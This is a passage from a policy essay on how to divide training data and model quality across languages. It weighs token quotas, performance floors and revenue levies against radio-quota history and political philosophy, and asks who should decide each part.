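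Quotas can also change the music that counts towards them. In an economic model of bands, record companies, stations and listeners, Richardson and Wilkie's *Faddists, Enthusiasts and Canadian Divas* (2015) finds that a quota for local content makes domestic music more international, and that adding a requirement for new music makes people worse off without encouraging record companies to sign new bands. The result is theoretical and concerns where music comes from, not its language, but it describes a plausible risk that stations forced to play domestic songs may look for those that sound most like the foreign hits they replace.

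Provendier and Victory wanted the regulator and the music centre to study how much of the success of French-language songs was due to quotas. They were still asking for this 23 years after the quota took effect, which shows how weak the causal evidence was. Most of the industry still supports quotas in principle, and so do many listeners. In a survey for the CRTC, 60% of French speakers supported Canada's French-language music rules, but 68% of respondents said that future rules for streaming shouldn't interfere with people's choice of what they hear.

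Quotas seem to work best when broadcasters need something the state controls, enough suitable material exists or can be made in time, the audience can't easily leave, and the regulator can check compliance by listening. Few of these conditions hold for frontier models. Quotas also need amending, because broadcasters look for the easiest way to meet them.

### A minimum share of training tokens

An hour of radio has room for about 15 songs, so each French song takes the place of another, and everyone listening hears it. A developer with more money can train on more text, so adding French text need not displace other text. Users see only the model's answers, which also depend on much else. A rule about a language's share of tokens therefore controls what users see less directly than a radio quota controls what listeners hear.

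Suppose a law required Swahili to make up 1% of a training run of 15 trillion tokens, or 150 billion tokens. The developer could meet the quota by repeating the 770 million tokens of Swahili in the corpus behind *ATLAS* 195 times, much as a radio station could meet one by replaying the same ten songs, but the model would memorise much of the text.

Translation would do less harm and cost little. If 100 billion tokens of English became 150 billion in Swahili, translating them at the speed Nvidia reported for Indian languages would take about 33,500 chip-hours, or roughly $100,000 at $3 an hour. The result would satisfy the law without adding any text written by a Swahili speaker. The translations might well improve the model's grammar, but they would describe the world as English-language writers see it. This would be an extreme form of what Richardson and Wilkie predicted for music, where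 content that legally counts as domestic is foreign in substance.

An even worse shortcut is to change the tokenizer. If it split Swahili into twice as many tokens, the developer would need only half as much text to reach 150 billion, and Swahili speakers would pay more per sentence.

Other tricks that radio stations use to get around quotas have equivalents in training. A developer could put the required text in the first stage of training and keep the last stage, when text may have more influence, for English and code, much as a station could play its required French songs at dawn. It could also argue that computer code, like an instrumental, has no language and should be left out of the total used to calculate the quota. If a page that is 51% Swahili counted in full toward a Swahili quota, developers would have a reason to collect mixed pages that contain a lot of English.

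A regulator could close most of these gaps by counting only distinct words written by people, as a good disclosure rule would, and setting a separate minimum for each stage of training. But all 770 million available tokens of Swahili make up only about 0.005% of a 15-trillion-token run, so developers could not meet a 1% quota under these rules, and a 0.005% quota would change almost nothing. Developers could easily meet a low minimum for French or German, but those languages hardly need one.

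Quotas for many languages would also compete for shares of the same training data. France's radio quota takes no airtime from Canada, because each country regulates its own stations, but a frontier developer usually sells the same model everywhere. If each of the European Union's 23 official languages other than English and each of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution had a right to 2% of the tokens, those 45 languages would take up 90%, leaving 10% for everything else, including English, Chinese, Arabic, Swahili and code. Developers could train separate models for different regions, at great cost, or ignore the smaller markets.

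A government also has less leverage over an AI company than over a radio station. France's quota bound only stations on terrestrial airwaves, according to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, and those stations couldn't operate without a frequency. An AI developer needs nothing similar from Kenya or Pakistan. It could withdraw its product or stop listing the language as supported, and speakers would move to a model beyond the regulator's reach, as radio listeners moved to Spotify. The European Union can bargain with access to its large market, but most countries whose languages are short of text have much smaller markets.

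The case for a token quota is strongest for languages with a moderate amount of text, such as Thai, Polish or Bengali. They have enough to meet a modest minimum, but a developer may still neglect them. Nvidia, for example, dropped Thai and Polish from the language list for its largest model. Requiring a minimum amount of distinct, human-written text would make such neglect harder, and the requirement could take effect before release, whereas tests of the finished model come later. But users might notice little difference, because improving the quality of the text seems to help a model more than adjusting each language's share. A developer forced to buy more Thai text might also save money by filtering it less carefully.

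### A minimum level of performance

A regulator could instead set a minimum performance level for each language in which many people use a model. The developer could reach that level with more text, better text, translation or post-training. Machine translation would count only to the extent that it improved the model's answers, and manipulating token counts through the tokenizer would not help.

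Choosing the level is the hard part. A fixed score soon becomes too easy as models improve. Requiring, say, 80% of the model's English score has two problems. Questions differ in difficulty between languages, and a developer could close the gap by making the model worse in English. Comparing models on the same questions in the same language avoids both problems. The scores below illustrate this comparison, using the local-knowledge test by Chen and colleagues. Each is a percentage of the score of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

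| Model | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 | 72 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 52 | 44 |

With a floor of 75%, GPT-5.5 would pass in both Japanese and Thai, while Doubao and Claude Opus 4.6 would fail in both. Claude Opus 4.7 would pass in Japanese but fail in Thai, quite possibly because it declined to answer so many questions. A fine for that failure might encourage Anthropic to make the model guess. The tests would therefore have to reward a model for declining to answer when it would otherwise be guessing, and cover everyday tasks and safety as well as local facts.

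A relative floor also does little where every model is bad. If the best model writes poor Greenlandic, another could reach 75% of its score and still be useless. For such languages, a regulator would need native speakers to define what counts as usable, and should expect no model to pass for some time. Small, cheap models need a lower floor than the best ones, or companies might withdraw the versions that poorer users can afford.

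Withdrawal is also the main danger in choosing a penalty. Banning a model because its Tamil is weak would leave Tamil speakers with less choice. It would be better to publish the score, warn users in that language, and give the developer a deadline, with fines if it did nothing. Arcom treats radio stations in roughly this way, but a regulator of models would have to move faster, because a model that failed a test in December might have been replaced by the time a formal notice arrived in June.

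Unlike the testing pledge that companies made in New Delhi, a performance floor would set a minimum score and attach a consequence to missing it. It would also cost more to run than a radio quota, because an operator can identify the language of a song in seconds, while judging whether medical advice in Hausa is accurate takes a Hausa-speaking health worker and a good set of private test questions. The expense is a reason to start with a few dozen widely used languages.

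### A levy that pays for text and tests

Unlike a performance floor, a levy on developers could create text in languages that have none. Developers would pay a small part of their revenue to fund writing, recording, transcription and tests. The levy would work more like the funding of S4C or Māori radio than like a quota.

If a group of countries charged 0.1% on $50 billion of annual AI revenue, they would raise $50 million a year. At $18 an hour, the rate that SEA-Guard's reviewers earned, that would pay for nearly 2.8 million hours of work. If each hour produced 500 words of original or carefully transcribed text, the total would be about 1.4 billion words, or 2.8 billion tokens at two tokens per word. If all of it were in Swahili, it would be more than three times the amount of Swahili in the *ATLAS* corpus. Divided equally among 50 languages, it would come to 28 million words each, which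 would greatly increase the supply of Greenlandic text but add only modestly to the supply of Swahili. Licensing existing books and radio archives would usually produce more text for the money.

Canada's experience with streaming shows how politically vulnerable such a charge can be. The broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, decided to make streaming companies contribute 15% of their Canadian revenues to domestic news and entertainment. In June 2026, the government ordered it to review the decision and promised new instructions focused on affordability. The year before, Canada had dropped a 3% tax on large American technology companies. An AI levy would face the same complaint that customers end up paying, and probably the same pressure from the United States. But a rate of 0.1% would be easier to defend than 15%, and in the survey for the CRTC, 53% of respondents agreed that streaming services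 should have to support Canadian broadcasting.

The fund would also have to decide what to buy. A ministry running it could favour official history or the majority language, while a panel of publishers might favour its own back catalogues. Communities that want to keep control of their recordings, as Te Hiku does, should be able to accept money for transcription without handing the results to every company. Text the fund buys for general use could go into an open collection like Iceland's, where small developers and national projects could use it too.

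A company could pay the levy without training on the new Yoruba text and continue to serve Yoruba speakers badly, so the levy needs to be paired with a minimum performance standard. Where good text is missing, the standard could start low and rise as the fund paid for more text, as Ukraine's radio quota rose from 25% to 35%. Yoruba speakers would then know by what date the model was supposed to work.

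## Who has standing to decide, and by what rule

A language mix that suits one purpose may be bad for another, so people can't judge a mix without agreeing on what it is for. In *Equal Recognition*, a reply to critics, the political philosopher Patten (2015) separates claims about who should decide from the standards that should guide them. If the decision moved from a company to a parliament or a tribal council, the new decider would still need a rule for weighing Hindi against Yoruba.

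### Counting speakers or counting languages

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a measure of how well a technology serves the world. Each language gets a usefulness score, u, which is the technology's performance in that language divided by the best possible performance. Each language also gets a weight based on its number of speakers, n:

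weight = n^τ ÷ (the sum of n^τ over all languages)

total = the sum of weight × u over all languages.

At τ = 1 every speaker counts equally, and at τ = 0 every language does. The formula is the same as in temperature sampling, with speakers in place of tokens and τ in place of 1/T, but here it determines how much each language matters, not how much text it gets.

Suppose a model's usefulness is 0.9 in a language with 1 billion speakers, 0.6 in one with 100 million, and 0.2 in one with 1 million. The developer can afford one of three equally priced improvements.

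| | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total before any improvement | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Gain from raising the largest language from 0.9 to 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.017 |
| Gain from raising the middle language from 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.067 |
| Gain from raising the smallest language from 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.0003 | 0.007 | 0.1 |

Each value of τ favours a different language. Blasi and colleagues found the same with real data. Weighting languages by number of speakers gave priority to Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which already had fairly good language technology. Weighting every language equally favoured very small ones such as Warlpiri and North Sámi, and an intermediate setting favoured languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba.

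No experiment can show which τ is right. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), a study of Indian languages, chose τ = 1 because its aim was "people-centric". That is a good reason, since a person doesn't matter more for speaking a rare language. But the choice relies on accurate usefulness scores, and Blasi and colleagues concede that real usefulness may not rise in a straight line with performance. Raising performance from 0.2 to 0.5 might turn a model nobody can trust with a medical question into one people can use with care, which could be worth far more than six times as much as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95.

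The weights also don't account for whether people can use another language instead. A Welsh speaker who is fluent in English loses much less from a model's poor Welsh than someone who speaks only Amharic loses from its poor Amharic. A single score per language hides differences among its speakers. In question-answering tests, usefulness was about 10% lower for coastal Swahili speakers in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya.

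### Equal results or a guaranteed minimum

Another approach is to judge a model by the gaps between languages instead of the total. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) defines a fair model as one with the same loss in every language. A model that is equally bad in all of them would meet this definition, so it seems clearly wrong as a target for a regulator.

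Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) preferred a rule from the philosopher John Rawls, under which the developer makes the technology work as well as possible for the worst-served language. *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (2021) reports that they preferred it because putting the most marginalised languages first leads to a more equal outcome once every language has the technology. In the three-language example, all the effort would go to the smallest language until it reached 0.6, regardless of the effect on the other 1,100 million people.

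Tokenizers provide a small working example of this rule. The usual method builds a vocabulary by repeatedly joining the pair of pieces that occurs most often, which favours languages with the most text. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) instead finds the language whose text currently takes the most tokens and makes the join that shortens that text most. Once further joins hardly shorten that language's text, one version relaxes the goal of equality to keep helping other languages. A developer would reach a similar limit with Greenlandic, where extra effort achieves little until people write more good text.

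A guaranteed minimum avoids that problem. With a minimum of 0.5, the developer raises the smallest language from 0.2 to 0.5, then uses the rest where it helps the most people. Developers can't yet guarantee a minimum for every language, because somebody has to test each one. Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury (2023), in *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English*, judged it infeasible to build fairness tests that cover all the world's languages and cultures. For now, the guarantee can cover only languages with enough users and willing testers.

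### Valuing a language by what it contributes

A developer who has chosen a goal still has to find the language mix that meets it. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat training as a game in which languages cooperate. To find what Japanese contributes to Chinese, for example, they measure how much the loss on Chinese falls when Japanese joins a group of training languages, then average the result over every order in which the languages could join. This average is called the Shapley value. Calculating it exactly for ten languages would require training 1,023 models, so they approximate it from a single run.

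They rescale the values so that the most helpful language for each target scores 1, and add them up in proportion to the mix:

support for language j = the sum of (share of language i × contribution of i to j) over all languages i.

The predicted loss in j is an ordinary scaling law multiplied by that support to a negative power, so more support means lower loss. A search then finds the mix with the lowest weighted total loss. These are parts of the mixes it returned for three goals, in per cent:

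| Goal | English | Chinese | German | Croatian | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total loss in ten languages | 26.0 | 20.2 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The same, with each loss divided by that of a single-language model | 18.1 | 19.7 | 15.4 | 12.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Best average score on a commonsense test in five languages | 95.7 | not included | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

English's share ranges from 18% to 96%, depending on the goal. The mix in the last row scored 35.6% on a test where guessing gives about 25%, only 0.1 points above the proportions of a standard web corpus, so it isn't a recipe to follow. In a model of 243 million parameters, the first mix had a total loss 1.4% lower than equal shares did.

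In the first row all ten languages counted equally, yet Chinese got 13 times as much text as French. French presumably needed less because English and German text helps with it. (The total doesn't show whether French itself benefited.) A small share is therefore poor evidence that a developer cares little about a language's speakers. To judge that, outsiders would need to know either the results in each language or the weight the developer gave each language.

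Cao and colleagues use the contributions to predict loss, and whoever runs the search sets the importance weights. The contributions would be a poor measure of what speakers deserve, because Korean would count for less than Spanish merely for resembling fewer other languages. Cao and colleagues suggest basing the weights on how much text exists in each language, but that would bring the web's imbalance back through the search's goal.

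### What philosophers say about fair treatment of languages

Political philosophers have debated a similar question about how much weight to give each language in schools, courts and parliaments. Van Parijs (2010), in *The linguistic territoriality principle*, finds three kinds of injustice in the dominance of English. Native speakers get a shared language without effort while others work to learn it, native speakers have better opportunities, and the privilege given to one language treats speakers of other languages as inferior. Van Parijs wants English to spread faster because the first two injustices should shrink as more people learn it, but this makes the third worse. To address the third, he proposes letting each language be "queen" in its own territory, as the language of schooling and public life.

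On this view, Dutch people could accept a model trained mostly on English, as long as it worked well in Dutch wherever Dutch schools and offices used it. The theory is less useful for a chatbot on somebody's phone. Van Parijs admits that communication on the web has no territory, and that the world has over 6,000 languages but only about 200 states. A reviewer in Times Higher Education objected that Van Parijs dismisses the hopes of smaller language groups rather arbitrarily.

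Patten (2001) points out in *Political Theory and Language Policy* that a state can do without an official religion but not without a language. Developers are in the same position, because one that leaves every language at its natural share still favours the people who publish most online. Patten compares three policies: recognising languages equally, encouraging everyone to share one language, and protecting weak languages so that all do equally well. Patten's default is equal recognition, unless circumstances give one of the other policies a strong case.

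Patten wants equality between people, so equal recognition implies the same resources per head, not equal results or equal spending on each language. Someone who divides $100 among four people treats them equally by giving each $25, even if they end up unequally happy. Under this rule, speakers of a small language may get basic health care in it but not every specialist service. For a model, the equivalent might be safe, reliable everyday answers in Faroese without the same skill at drafting contracts. Patten (2015), in *Language and Distributive Justice*, allows extra protection where people want their language to survive but each has practical reasons to use a bigger one.

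The duties Patten describes apply to public institutions, and a private company doesn't obviously owe its customers the same neutrality. But a ministry that uses a chatbot to answer questions about benefits still has those duties, even if it buys the chatbot from abroad.

Will Kymlicka bases minority rights on people's need for their own culture, which gives them meaningful options in life, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) explains. He argues that being born into a minority is bad luck, so the majority should share the burden of making up for it. He would give the strongest rights, including self-government, to Indigenous peoples and national minorities because states incorporated them by force. Immigrants would get weaker rights because they chose to move.

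This supports giving Māori or Sámi more weight than their numbers would give them. But the distinction between minorities and immigrants fits a worldwide model badly. A Turkish speaker in Berlin and one in Ankara benefit from the same training text, so a developer would save nothing by deciding that the Berlin speaker has a weaker claim.

The three disagree about much, but none assumes that an outcome is fair just because nobody planned it. They give some support to a guaranteed minimum and to extra help for vulnerable languages, but none calls for an equal number of tokens per language.

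### Developers and their customers

Developers have far more of the relevant knowledge and ability to act than anyone else. Only they can run the trials that show how an extra billion tokens of Thai affects a model's Hindi, and then change the mix the following week. Guo and colleagues also found that the best language shares change as the total amount of text grows, so a committee's percentages could be out of date before training finished.

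The difficulty is that companies have an interest in favouring customers who pay more. If 10 million customers pay $200 a year each and 100 million others pay $20, the two groups bring in the same revenue, so a company guided by revenue gives each person in the second group a tenth of the weight of a person in the first. Blasi and colleagues found that the number of research papers on a language tracked the estimated wealth of its users more closely than how many users it had. Those papers were academic and mostly written before chatbots took off, but a company has even more reason to favour wealthier users. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) likewise argues that platforms reward engagement, which favours languages that are already dominant.

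Companies don't choose languages by revenue alone. Anthropic has trained on Breton, which can't be worth much commercially. But speakers can't rely on this generosity, because a company may withdraw it without asking them. Nvidia, for example, dropped Thai and Polish when it shortened its list of languages.

Customers might hold developers accountable by leaving. A market can also reveal preferences that officials wouldn't guess. Many bilingual Welsh speakers, for example, may prefer a model that writes better code to one that writes better Welsh. Patten draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin to explain how a market could divide resources fairly if everyone started with equal purchasing power, which AI users don't have.

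Even among people with equal incomes, demand can understate how much speakers want their language to survive. Van Parijs describes shopkeepers who want to keep their language alive but serve customers in a stronger one, because each would lose business by refusing and wouldn't save the language. Similarly, a Yoruba speaker who gets better answers in English will sensibly ask in English. The developer then sees little demand for Yoruba and spends less on it, so answers in Yoruba don't improve.

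Competition helps when several models are already decent in a language. Icelandic speakers, for example, could turn to Anthropic when its model beat OpenAI's in Icelandic. Competition helps Khmer or Twi speakers much less if every model they can afford is poor in their language, and they have the most reason to complain.

### States and language communities

Governments can force a company to act against its wishes, and voters can remove some governments. Governments also pay for schools, archives and tests, so they have a stake in how well a model handles the national language.

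But if France could fix the share of French in a model used worldwide, it would also limit the share left for Swahili, whose speakers can't vote in France. States often fail to protect other languages even at home. Van Parijs describes how they spread national languages at the expense of local ones through compulsory schooling and military service. A government that controls its press has a further conflict of interest, because more text in its language may put more of its own messaging in the model.

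Both objections weaken if the state regulates how people on its territory may use a model but not the language mix of its training data. Thailand could require any model used in its hospitals to pass a test in Thai and let the developer decide how to meet that requirement. The test should also cover Malay and the other languages that patients in Thailand speak. An elected government may still neglect these languages, so somebody outside the ministry should choose the languages and mark the answers.

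Speakers of a language can judge things that a ministry or an engineer can't learn from data, such as whether a sentence is good Greenlandic or whether an elder meant a recording for strangers. They also live with the consequences if the model is bad. Kymlicka's argument gives Indigenous peoples a particular claim to make such judgements themselves.

Knowing its own language well doesn't qualify a community to set the whole mix. Te Hiku Media knows what good Māori sounds like, but it can't use that knowledge to decide how much Bengali the developer should give up. Every community would reasonably ask for more text in its own language if others had to accept less. Communities can also overrule their own members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a Pueblo rule that denies membership to the children of women who marry outside the group.

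These worries apply much less to a community's control over an archive or a test. A community can refuse to hand over its recordings, or declare a model's grammar unacceptable, without deciding anything for speakers of other languages. Members who disagree can still offer their own writing.

### An international or independent body

An international body would at least cover everywhere the model is used. It could weigh every language at once, and it wouldn't earn more by pleasing wealthy customers.

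But its members would have to agree on how to vote, which reopens the argument about τ. One vote per state would give Iceland as much influence as India, while votes weighted by population would leave speakers of the smallest languages with almost none. The European Union is a discouraging example, even though its members have much more in common than the world's states do. Van Parijs noted in 2010 that the European Parliament's plaques gave its name in all 23 official languages of the time, while its members were under growing pressure to speak English. An international body could easily end up treating languages equally only in such formalities. The countries where the leading developers are based could also ignore its orders.

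A body that only measured would need far less agreement. The measure from Blasi and colleagues suits this job well because they offered it as common ground for organisations with different priorities. Testers could publish a model's usefulness in each language, then the total at τ = 0, 0.5 and 1. People who care about the number of speakers and people who care about small languages could use the same table. If a new version raised the total at τ = 1 but lowered it at τ = 0, everyone could see that the gains had gone mainly to big languages.

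Such a body needs money that doesn't come from the companies it grades. It also must not choose languages just because tests for them already exist.

### Dividing the decision

No candidate is good at all of this, but the decision comes apart fairly easily.

| Decision | Who should make it | Limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a private or sacred archive may enter the training data | The community or people who made it | No veto over what other speakers publish |
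| How well a model must work in a language | States, for use on their territory, with native speakers judging the answers | No power to set shares of tokens |
| Which figures to publish, and how to check them | An independent body, backed by law where states are willing | No power to change the mix |
| The final weights and the mix | The developer | It must respect refusals, meet the minimums and explain its priorities |

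The last limit matters because readers can't infer priorities from shares alone, as the French figure in Cao and colleagues' mix shows. A developer may not have a formal list of weights, but it knows which languages it tests before release and how much decline it will accept in each. It could publish that without revealing much confidential information.

These powers can conflict. Suppose New Zealand required a voice assistant to understand elderly Māori speakers, and Te Hiku refused to share its recordings. The developer could pay other speakers, offer Te Hiku better terms or ask for more time. The requirement would strengthen Te Hiku's bargaining position by making its recordings more valuable, but it would also tempt the government to pressure Te Hiku to agree. Te Hiku's refusal should stand in that case, because a state can extend a deadline but nobody can reliably remove recordings from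 a released model. The drawback is that some elders would wait longer for an assistant that understood them.

Minimums set by different countries could also compete for money and model capacity, although they don't have to fit within 100% of the training data as token quotas do. When a developer can't meet them all, it should start with languages whose speakers have no other language they can use well. Patten's argument supports this order, since the need to communicate is most pressing for people who know none of the languages that public services use. The developer could rank languages with similar needs by number of speakers.

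This arrangement works least well for languages without a government behind them. Blasi and colleagues list Kurdish among the large but severely underserved languages. Its speakers live mainly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria and are a minority in all four, so they can't count on any national government to demand a good model for them. An independent body could test Kurdish anyway, but it couldn't fine anyone for a bad result. A regulator of a large market, such as the European Union, could impose fines, and it could set its minimums for every language with enough users in Europe, including languages that no member state has made official.
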